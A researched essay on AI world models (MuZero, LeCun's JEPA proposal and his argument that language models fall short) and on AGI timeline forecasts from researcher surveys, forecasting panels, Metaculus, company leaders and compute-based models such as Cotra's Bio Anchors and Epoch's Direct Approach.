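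Schrittwieser and colleagues also measured how much extra search helped. In Go, MuZero kept improving when it searched far longer than it had in training. In Atari the gains were smaller and soon levelled off, which they thought might be due to a less accurate model. This is consistent with compounding error limiting how far ahead a learned model is useful. MuZero is also limited because its model is trained to keep only what matters for winning one game, so nothing in its training makes it keep information that would help only with a different goal.

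### LeCun's proposal and JEPA

LeCun wanted a single world model that an agent could use for many tasks. His 2022 paper is a statement of position and not a report of experiments. It proposes an agent with six modules:

- *Perception* estimates the current state of the world.
- The *world model* predicts future states for a proposed series of actions and fills in what the sensors miss.
- The *cost* module scores each state. Its fixed part covers basic matters such as damage or low energy, and a trainable critic predicts future costs.
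- The *actor* proposes actions and adjusts them to reduce the predicted cost.
- *Short-term memory* stores states and their costs.
- The *configurator* prepares the other modules for the task at hand, for example by setting a subgoal.

The agent can react at once or plan as the toy car does, and it can use the results of planning to train faster reactions. LeCun admitted that the configurator was the most mysterious part and left open how it would learn to divide a task into subgoals. He gave no date for the whole system but thought it would probably take many years. He also said that designing and training world models was arguably the main obstacle to real progress in AI "over the next decades".

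His main technical objection is to models that generate every detail of what they predict. No model can forecast how each leaf on a tree will move or the exact ripples on a pond, and a network that learns by predicting every pixel uses much of its capacity trying to do so. Ha and Schmidhuber's encoder and Dreamer predict in compressed form, but they are still open to this criticism because both learn partly by reconstructing images. Text is easier to handle because a network can give a probability to every word in its vocabulary, but not to every possible video frame. Still, a writer can express one thought in many ways, so a model that predicts words has to learn the wording as well as the thought.

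LeCun's alternative is a *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), which predicts a representation of the future instead of the future itself. Suppose *x* is a video of a car approaching a fork in the road, and *y* is the next few seconds of video.

1. One encoder turns *x* into a representation *s*ₓ, and another turns *y* into *s*ᵧ.
2. A predictor estimates *s*ᵧ from *s*ₓ and a small extra variable *z*, which stands for what the first video can't reveal, such as whether the car will turn left or right.
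3. Training reduces the distance between the estimate and *s*ᵧ.

The representation can keep the car's position and speed and leave out the trees by the road. LeCun also proposed stacking several JEPAs, so that higher levels make longer and vaguer predictions. A driver can't foresee every movement of the steering wheel on the way to work but can predict the arrival time fairly well. Stacking would also reduce compounding error. If a higher level covered the 20 steps of the earlier example in two predictions, each 95% reliable, both would be right about 90% of the time, compared with 36% for all 20 single-step predictions. The first open question on LeCun's list was whether anyone could train such a stack from video. Meta later trained single-level video versions, including V-JEPA 2.

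One easy way for a JEPA to predict perfectly is for both encoders to output the same constant, such as a row of zeros, for every video, but the representations are then useless. Researchers call this *collapse*. A network that has to predict the actual pixels can't do this, because the pixels are fixed.

One remedy is *contrastive* training, which also shows the network mismatched pairs of videos and penalizes it when it rates them as compatible. LeCun thought this would need too many mismatched pairs when the representations are large, and he preferred methods such as VICReg, which add two penalties to the prediction error. The *variance* penalty applies when any number in the representation barely changes from one video to the next, which rules out a constant output. The network could satisfy that penalty by copying one varying number into every position, so the *covariance* penalty applies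 when different positions rise and fall together. The amount of information in the extra variable *z* must also be limited, because otherwise *z* could carry the answer and the predictor could ignore the first video.

### The argument that language models are not enough

LeCun's view of language models follows from the same ideas. His 2022 paper and his LeCun (2023) slides support an argument along these lines:

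1. Human-level intelligence requires common sense about the physical world and the ability to plan by predicting the results of actions.
2. Much of this common sense does not appear in any text, because people acquire it by watching and handling things.
3. A system that learns only from text can't recover what the text leaves out.
4. A language model produces each word with a fixed amount of computation and has no separate part that searches through actions and their outcomes.
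5. Larger networks and more text will not remove these limits.
6. Language models alone will therefore not reach human-level intelligence.

Premises 2, 3 and 5 are empirical. Premise 2 is plausible, but premises 3 and 5 are predictions about what training can achieve, and the argument depends mostly on them. Premise 1 depends partly on what "human-level" means. Premise 4 fairly describes how the language models of 2022 produced a single word, but whether a model can search by writing out many words is an empirical question.

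In talks from 2023, LeCun also argued that errors compound. If each word has a small, independent chance of taking an answer off course, the chance that the answer stays correct shrinks exponentially with its length. With a 0.1% chance per word, an answer of 1,000 words would stay on course only 37% of the time. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion holds only if a model can't recover from a mistake. Models trained since 2024 to write out long chains of reasoning often go back and correct their errors, so the formula is a poor guide to what they can do.

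The main reply to premise 3 is that predicting text well may require an inner world model, so training would produce one. Suppose a story has Anna put her keys in a bag, leave the bag at the office and go home to look for the keys. Keeping track of where the keys are helps to predict how the story continues. Training on billions of such passages therefore favors a network that represents the situations they describe, including physical facts that the text doesn't state. Training on images and video, which is now common, also supplies some of what text lacks according to premise 2.

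This reply accepts much of LeCun's starting point. According to Quanta Magazine, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Yoshua Bengio of the research institute Mila agree with him that truly intelligent systems will need world models. The dispute is over whether such a model needs its own architecture. The reply does less to answer premise 4, because a system that represents where the keys are still needs a plan for finding them. Researchers can check premise 3 more directly, by training a sequence model on the moves of a board game or on routes through a city and then testing whether it has an internal representation of the board or the map.

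## 2016 to 2026: researcher surveys, forecasting panels and company statements

Müller and Bostrom's median of 2040 relied heavily on answers from people who had attended conferences about AGI. In 2016 AI Impacts began surveying a wider group, researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences, and it has since repeated almost the same questionnaire three times. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Forecasting panels, prediction sites and company heads have also given dates, some more than twenty years apart.

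### Four surveys of AI researchers

In every round, AI Impacts asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would become feasible. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption and to ignore how long employers might take to adopt the machines. Some respondents got a similar question about the automation of all occupations instead.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | Years away | 50% chance for all occupations |
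|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The HLMI date fits the approaching pattern, having gone from 45 years away to 18 in eight years. From 2016 to 2022 the gap shrank by eight years, two more than had passed. It then shrank by 13 years in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, and by another six the year after.

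Good forecasters should be about as likely to move their dates later as earlier, because they should already have made any revision they can foresee. Three moves in the same direction are therefore weak evidence that AI researchers, as a group, were slow to account for progress. But the group surveyed also changed. The first two rounds went to researchers who had published at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the last two went to researchers who had published at six venues.

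Most people invited never answered. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for the 2024 round, got 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. In the discussion of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a commenter argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI may have ignored the 2023 invitation and would have answered differently. AI Impacts found that most groups had responded to that survey at similar rates, which is some reassurance, but it couldn't check whether people who didn't reply held different opinions.

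The sample could be skewed in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. But AI Impacts thinks its latest round underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues it draws on. The answers were about 21 months old when they were published, a long time in this field.

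### "All tasks" and "all occupations"

Respondents expect full automation of occupations much later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a gap of 69 years in 2023, and the gap was 56 years in 2024. Since occupations are made up of tasks, full automation should come no later than HLMI. AI Impacts says it is unclear why the difference is so large.

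The order of the questions may explain part of the difference. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to estimate when four specific ones, including surgeon and AI researcher, would be automated, and then name an occupation they expected to be among the last. They therefore had a hard case in mind when they reached the main question. "Every task" is more abstract and may not bring one to mind.

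AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes two versions of the HLMI question. Some respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and others gave the chance of its arrival within set numbers of years. The second version tends to produce later dates. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's three answers, averages the curves, and takes the year in which the average passes 50%. The 2042 date therefore comes from a pooled curve and may not match any particular researcher's view.

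AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the task and occupation answers and gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. It recommends always quoting two such points rather than the 50% year alone. That seems right, since quoting only 2042 means picking the earlier of two answers to what is logically almost the same question. The recent shift towards earlier dates is more robust than the dates themselves. Between 2022 and 2024, the HLMI date moved 17 years earlier and the occupation date 66 years earlier.

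### What researchers expect after HLMI

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) also asked about a version of Good's argument, which held that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. The median estimate was a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within thirty years of HLMI, but only a 10% chance within two years. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given 75% and 10% to similar questions.

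In 2022 the pooled forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2059. Combined with the 60% chance of vastly superhuman machines within 30 years of HLMI, that implies at least a roughly 30% chance of such machines by 2089. The implied chance is somewhat higher because HLMI could arrive after 2059 and superintelligence could still follow by 2089.

Few surveys cover when artificial superintelligence (ASI) itself might arrive. One exception is a poll of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 5.9% thought ASI already existed, 20.6% expected it in six to ten years and 12.7% thought it could take more than 25 years. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* adds that 69.6% thought ASI would require a technological breakthrough.

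Of the same researchers, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. The median answer is therefore about 2029, 13 years earlier than AI Impacts' date for HLMI. Cybernews asked almost two years later and used an easier milestone, a system at least as good as a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks. Its sample is also so small that the 5.9% who believe superintelligence is already here are about six people.

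### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) studies how to make better forecasts. Since mid-2025 it has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. FRI puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who have strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

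In April and May 2026, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports, it asked about an AGI that meets three conditions:

- It is commercially available.
- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

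The word "every" makes this definition demanding, because a system that beat nearly all lawyers, programmers and physicists would still fail if good psychotherapists remained better at their job. In other respects the definition is easier to meet than HLMI, because the system needs no robot body and can cost more than a person. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a median of 2034. He forecasts adoption separately, giving an even chance that AI would be doing half of those jobs within ten years of becoming able to do 90% of them.

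The median expert on FRI's panel gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. If it did, the median year was 2050. It is easy to read this as an even chance of AGI by 2050, but the 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. To include it, multiply each conditional probability by 0.8:

| AGI by | If it arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
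| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%). This happens in about 2057, halfway between the rows for 2050 and 2065. The date is approximate because the calculation multiplies the medians of two sets of answers and assumes an even rise between the rows. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

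FRI asked whether more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, rather than directly asking whether it would exist. This gives FRI a way to settle the question, but the answers mix beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel.

A similar question in 2025 caused confusion. FRI described several scenarios for 2030 and asked what share of panelists would eventually pick each one as the closest match. The average expert's answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23%. FRI's own report, and later Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of the results, presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the expected share of panelists who pick a scenario is different from the probability that it happens.

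Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and thinks 95% of the panel would choose that scenario if it happened and 15% if it didn't. The panelist would answer 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 15%, or 23%. A panelist who gives rapid progress a 30% chance, but expects shares of 70% and about 3%, would also answer 23%. FRI corrected the wording, as recorded in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, but maintained that its main findings stood. The problem is probably smaller for the AGI question, because a majority would find it hard to deny a system that far ahead of most professionals. It could still shift the date by some years if the panel disagreed about borderline cases.

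### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit a forecast and revise it at any time, and the site combines the forecasts into a community median. It has two long-running questions on AGI. Each requires a single system to pass a set of tests:

| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a typed Turing test at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
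| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on a test of ambiguous pronouns, and a top-quarter score on the SAT's mathematics sections | An average of 90% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and at least 75% in each subject |
| Practical skill | Explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complex model car from its instructions |
| Programming | None | Solve 90% of a set of interview problems at the first attempt |
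| Community median, 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The medians come from Metaculus's list of questions on AGI, which showed about 1,800 forecasters on the first question and 1,900 on the second. Because a system has to pass every test, the date depends on the test that AI passes last. An AI that could outthink every scientist would not count as "general" until it could also control a robot well enough to build the car. And a system could pass all four tests and still be unable to do most office jobs. So neither date is a forecast of HLMI or of FRI's AGI, let alone of superintelligence.

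The forecast date of August 2028 may also partly reflect forecasters' doubts about whether anyone will run the tests. The Loebner Prize has not taken place since 2019, and companies have little reason to spend money on *Montezuma's Revenge* today.

According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, the community's AGI forecasts have moved earlier over time. Most of that movement happened in 2022 and 2023, when both medians fell by more than a decade. The median for the harder question has since stayed in the early 2030s, so the forecast time remaining has fallen by about a year each year. Metaculus also has a question about how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligence. The answer gives a date for superintelligence only when added to a forecast for weakly general AI.

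### How the panels' earlier forecasts turned out

Only some of the shorter forecasts can be checked so far. In 2022 FRI held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts debated and forecast a wide range of risks. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds the two groups about equally accurate overall.

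Both groups underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. For the result AI achieved on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the superforecasters had given a 9.3% chance and the experts 21.4%. Both groups also underestimated progress on the other AI benchmarks in the tournament, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation.

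Forecasts about research mathematics have moved earlier too. In 2023 AI Impacts' respondents expected AI to take 22 years to prove publishable theorems and 27 years, or until 2050, to solve a long-standing open problem, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Two years later, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the famous Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Some of that difference may arise because the 2025 forecast included problems that AI only helped to solve. The experts also disagreed widely, with the most optimistic quarter at 81% and the least optimistic at 30%.

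The 2026 panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon also look too cautious. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the best AI model completes 80% of the time. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3.1 hours, so it had recorded more than four-fifths of the expected increase within eighteen days.

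The experts' longer forecast also fits poorly with their shorter one. They expected the rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, a little over one doubling, to take about eight months. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours is also a little over one doubling, so at the same pace AI would reach 8 hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert said 2030. The superforecasters said 2028, which is much closer to what their own short-term forecast implies. The experts may have had reasons to expect a sharp slowdown, or they may not have compared their two answers.

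Forecasters who were too slow on benchmarks may not be too slow on AGI, because benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to score, and AI tends to improve fastest on those. Still, the tournament misses and the early result on METR's time horizon are some reason to expect AGI earlier than the panel does. The panel has begun to move in that direction. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, more of its members raised their forecasts of AI's impact on society by 2040 than lowered them, although most changed little.

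### What company leaders have predicted

The heads of AI companies give much earlier dates. In a September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days from then is early 2030, and three thousand is late 2032. In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, he said that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, or about 2028.

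Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI", meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields that can work on its own for days or weeks. In October 2024 he wrote that it could come as early as 2026, and in January 2026 that it could be one or two years away, or considerably further. Both statements are about how soon it might arrive, so an arrival in 2035 would not contradict them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave something closer to a median in January 2026, when he put the chance of a system with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade at 50%.

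Elon Musk of xAI has made the most easily checked predictions. In March 2024 he wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. At Davos in January 2026, he expected the first milestone by the end of 2026 or in 2027, and the second around 2030 or 2031. Nearly two years later, he still put both milestones about as far away as before. This fits the receding pattern, though it comes from only two statements by one forecaster.

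These leaders see evidence that outsiders don't, including unreleased models, the results of training experiments and plans for new data centres. But a company's best internal model is usually only months ahead of its public one. That lead could justify a forecast some months earlier, or perhaps a year or two earlier if internal models are improving faster than public ones. It seems unlikely to explain the twenty-year gap between Altman's forecast and that of FRI's panel.

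They also have a commercial interest in early dates, because their companies need investors to pay for computing power long before it earns anything. That is a reason to discount their statements, but it doesn't show that they are insincere. Like AGI researchers, they may have been drawn to the work because they already expected early dates.

Interviews suggest that the disagreement extends beyond the people who raise money. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. Many company researchers own shares, so they partly share their employers' interests, but they also use the newest systems every day. We can't tell from the interviews which matters more.

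The record so far is some reason to move both groups' forecasts towards each other, because the panels have underestimated measurable progress and Musk's predicted dates have been too early. The table below leaves out the AI Futures Project's forecasts. All the forecasts in it predate METR's November 2026 report, after which some forecasters revised their dates.

| Source | Date asked | Milestone | Median or stated date |
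|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2016 | HLMI | 2061 |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | HLMI | 2059 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | All occupations automatable | 2098 |
| FRI experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, 90th percentile in every non-physical occupation | 2050 if before 2100; about 2057 overall |
| FRI superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 if before 2100 |
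| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "General" AI, including robotics | October 2032 |
| Cybernews | October 2026 | AGI, a well-trained person's level on a wide range of tasks | About 2029 |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | All human cognitive abilities | About 2030 |
| Amodei | January 2026 | "Powerful AI" | Possibly 2027–2028 (not a median) |
| Musk | January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | 2026–2027 (not a median) |
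| Altman | February 2026 | Early superintelligence | Possibly about 2028 (not a median) |

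## 2020 to 2023: forecasts from the growth of computing power

Bostrom compared the speed of supercomputers with his estimates of the brain's processing speed. Supercomputers passed those estimates without becoming intelligent. A neural network also has to be trained, which takes far more computation than using it once. From 2020, forecasters therefore asked how much computation training a human-level system would take, and when someone could afford it.

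### Cotra's biological anchors

The most influential of these forecasts is *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), usually known as "Bio Anchors", which Ajeya Cotra wrote at the foundation Open Philanthropy. She forecast *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This milestone is defined by AI's effects rather than its abilities, so it doesn't exactly match AGI or superintelligence.

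Forecasters measure training computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³. Nobody knew how many FLOP transformative AI would take, so Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. She had six answers, which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide from a research institute that tracks AI trends, sets out with her weights:

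| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: one brain growing to adulthood | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution: all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

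The lifetime anchor is the amount of computation a brain performs from birth to age 32. Cotra gave it little weight, partly because machines are often less efficient than their natural counterparts. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time and that their average computing power was that of a nematode worm.

The neural network anchors assume that the AI does about as much computation as a brain for each second of experience. Cotra multiplied this by the amount of experience needed for training, which is the number of training examples times the length of each. The number of examples depends on the size of the network, according to *scaling laws*, which are measured relationships between a network's size, its training data and its performance. The length of each example is the *effective horizon*, the time it takes to tell whether a change to the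 network has made it better or worse. This takes about a second for a network that predicts the next word, but might take months for one that learns to run a company. Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years) and thought the horizon was her largest source of uncertainty. The genome anchor also uses a long horizon, but assumes the network has only as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes.

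She then projected what the largest training run could achieve in each year from 2025 to 2100:

1. Better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three and a half years.
2. The price of computation halves every two and a half years, and levels off after falling about a millionfold.
3. The largest run costs $1 billion in 2025. Spending then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

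Each anchor contributes its weight multiplied by the share of its range that is affordable by a given year, and the probability for that year is the sum of these contributions. For example, using invented shares, if all of the lifetime range, 70% of the short-horizon range, half of the genome range and 15% of the medium-horizon range were affordable, the total would be 5% + 10.5% + 5% + 4.5%, or 25%. Cotra's own inputs gave about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

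Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved her median for transformative AI to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050. The change was mainly because she now thought AI would be transformative once it could automate most AI research, which needs shorter horizons than automating all of science. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten, because newer chips were better, large companies got discounts and training runs used their chips more fully.

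### Why a tenfold error moves the date by only a year or two

Suppose transformative AI requires 10³⁴ FLOP with the algorithms of 2025, and the largest training run at the start of 2025 uses 10²⁶. The gap is a factor of 10⁸. If training computation grows 2.8 times a year and algorithms become 1.3 times as efficient, *effective compute*, which counts both kinds of progress, grows 2.8 × 1.3 = 3.64 times a year. The number of years needed to close the gap is

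log(10³⁴ ÷ 10²⁶) ÷ log(3.64) = 8 ÷ 0.561 ≈ 14.3.

That gives a date of 2039. The last column below repeats the calculation with growth rates of 3.6 and 3.0, which multiply to 10.8.

| Requirement (FLOP) | Date if effective compute grows 3.64 times a year | Date if it grows 10.8 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 2037 | 2031 |
| 10³⁴ | 2039 | 2032 |
| 10³⁵ | 2041 | 2033 |
| 10³⁷ | 2044 | 2035 |
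| 10⁴¹ | 2051 | 2039 |

Making the requirement ten times larger adds 1.8 years at the slower rate and one year at the faster rate. The faster rate brings the 10³⁴ date forward by more than six years. Small errors in the growth rate therefore shift the date more than large errors in the biological estimates, as long as growth stays steady.

Hadshar tested this in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, using forecasts from superforecasters in FRI's 2022 tournament. They expected the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years and spending on the largest run to double every 8.4 years, compared with 2.5 years for both in Cotra's forecast. These and their other inputs moved the model's median from 2050 to about 2090, although the biological part stayed the same. The superforecasters probably wouldn't have accepted the model, since with their inputs it gave transformative AI a 35%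 chance by 2070, while their own median estimate was under 4%.

### Do the biological comparisons carry any information?

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) rejects the method altogether. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI needs at each level of knowledge.
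2. Forecasters can extrapolate only the available computing power.
3. Brains and AI systems use computation in such different ways that the amount one uses says almost nothing about the amount the other needs.
4. A forecast based on the brain's computation therefore says almost nothing about the date.

For step 3 he compared computation with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He added that an estimate based on today's best method will tend to be too high, because researchers keep finding methods that need less computation and rarely lose them. He also cited a saying, attributed to Charles Platt, that AI forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 median was also thirty years away.

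In the main reply, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted much of this but defended the method as a way to set rough limits. He argued that if a brute-force method would work and somebody could afford it by 2050, somebody would probably have built transformative AI by then, using that method or a cheaper one. Yudkowsky's point about cheaper methods would therefore only make an earlier date more likely. Yudkowsky answered that the brute-force method might not work at all, and suspected that networks like GPT-3 would improve little beyond about the level of a GPT-4.

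So far, events have supported Cotra more than Yudkowsky on this point. Larger networks of broadly the same kind, with further training, have gone far beyond GPT-4. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds no change of method since 2020 large enough to make her approach irrelevant. The thirty-year saying also fits her badly, since the time between her forecast and its median date shrank from 30 years to 18 in two years. But Yudkowsky was right that her median was probably too late, and continued scaling doesn't show that the brain was the right yardstick, because a forecaster who had picked 10³⁴ FLOP at random would have got similar dates.

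Another objection is that anchors ranging from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP are too far apart to be useful. David Roodman mainly criticized this "ecumenical" approach in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*. Using such different anchors had little effect on the median, because the extreme ones roughly cancel out. According to Astral Codex Ten, keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

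More seriously, Cotra gave wide ranges for the requirement but single values for the growth rates. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that this made the model overconfident. The arithmetic above supports him, since the growth rates affect the date more than the requirement does.

The method also assumes that enough computation is sufficient, but a training run needs data too. A commenter on Cotra's update pointed out that her median model required about 22 trillion data points, while one estimate put all public text suitable for training at 3.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The shortage looked worse after DeepMind published its Chinchilla scaling laws in 2022, which showed that large networks need more data than Cotra had assumed. Companies can also train on video or on generated problems with checkable answers, but neither is certain to make up for the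 missing text.

Cotra thought her model overstated the chance of transformative AI in the first few years of the forecast, because missing data or regulation could delay it even if the computation was affordable. She thought it understated the chance later in the century, because researchers would have had time to find another way to build it.

### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

In 2023 Epoch AI published an alternative, the Direct Approach, which bases its forecast on scaling laws for language models instead of on the human brain. A language model predicts text better when it is trained with more computation, but some error will always remain because human writing is partly unpredictable. The avoidable error reflects how far the model's text differs from human text.

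1. Use a scaling law to find the avoidable error per token for a given amount of training computation.
2. Treat this error as the evidence that each token gives an ideal judge about whether a person or the model wrote the text.
3. Calculate how many tokens the judge needs to be reasonably sure.
4. Find the amount of training computation at which this number reaches the length of a demanding piece of work, such as a scientific paper.

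If an ideal judge can't tell the model's papers from a scientist's, the model can write papers as well as the scientist can. A model could be useful long before it reached that standard, so the result is best understood as an upper bound.

In a rough calculation with the published Chinchilla law, the computation required depends heavily on how perceptive the judge is. A model trained with 6 × 10²³ FLOP has an avoidable error of about 0.25 *nats* (units of information) per token. An ideal judge who starts with no opinion needs about 2.2 nats, or nine tokens, to be 90% sure. The number of tokens needed grows roughly as computation to the power of 0.15, so it would take a model trained with about 4 × 10⁴³ FLOP for the judge to need a whole 10,000-token paper. Real readers are much less perceptive than an ideal judge. If they need fifty times as many tokens, about 3 × 10³² FLOP would be enough.

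The assumption about readers therefore changes the requirement by eleven orders of magnitude, almost as much as the range of Cotra's anchors. The method avoids Yudkowsky's objection to comparing brains with machines, and it starts from measurements of actual AI systems. But it extends a scaling law far beyond the range in which anyone has tested it. It also counts every token equally, although one wrong step in a proof can make a paper worthless even if all of it reads like a scientist's work.

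### How the inputs turned out

Astral Codex Ten uses John Crox's comparison of Cotra's assumptions with more recent figures and projections from Epoch AI. Cotra expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year. According to Epoch's figures, training computation alone grew by about that factor, algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient each year, and effective compute therefore grew by a factor of 10.7 a year. The two growth rates for effective compute are roughly those in the table of dates above.

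Most of the difference came from algorithms. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI, who measured how much computation it took to match a 2012 image classifier called AlexNet. She then assumed slower progress than they had found, because researchers can't work directly on a transformative task that nobody has achieved yet. Estimates still differ widely:

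| Estimate | Time to halve the computation required | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image classification, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7 times |
| Cotra, for 2025–2100 | 2–3.5 years | 1.2–1.4 times |
| Superforecasters, image classification, 2024–2030 | 1.6 years | 1.5 times |
| Epoch AI, December 2022 | 9 months | 2.5 times |
| Epoch AI, as used by Crox | About 7.5 months | 3.0 times |

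Over ten years, a gain of 1.3 times a year multiplies efficiency by 14, and one of 3.0 times a year multiplies it by 59,000. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of task. Researchers had already found most of the easy savings for AlexNet-level image recognition, but the most advanced language models still had much more room to improve. There may be no single number that describes algorithmic progress in general, and forecasters who rely on one should show results for several values.

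Cotra forecast spending more accurately than the superforecasters did. She extrapolated the boom and predicted a $1 billion training run by 2025, though in 2022 she thought this less likely than before. The superforecasters added a cautious margin to current costs and expected the largest run to cost only $35 million by the end of 2024. Hadshar reports that Epoch's estimates had already passed $35 million in 2023, but were still less than a tenth of Cotra's figure.

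These inputs have become harder to check. The leading companies no longer routinely publish how much computation they use for training, and there are no reliable public estimates of it for the closed models of 2026. Outsiders can count chips and measure data centres, but they can't see how a company divides its computing power between training, experiments and serving customers. Anyone who extends the trend in training computation through 2026 is therefore partly assuming that it has continued.

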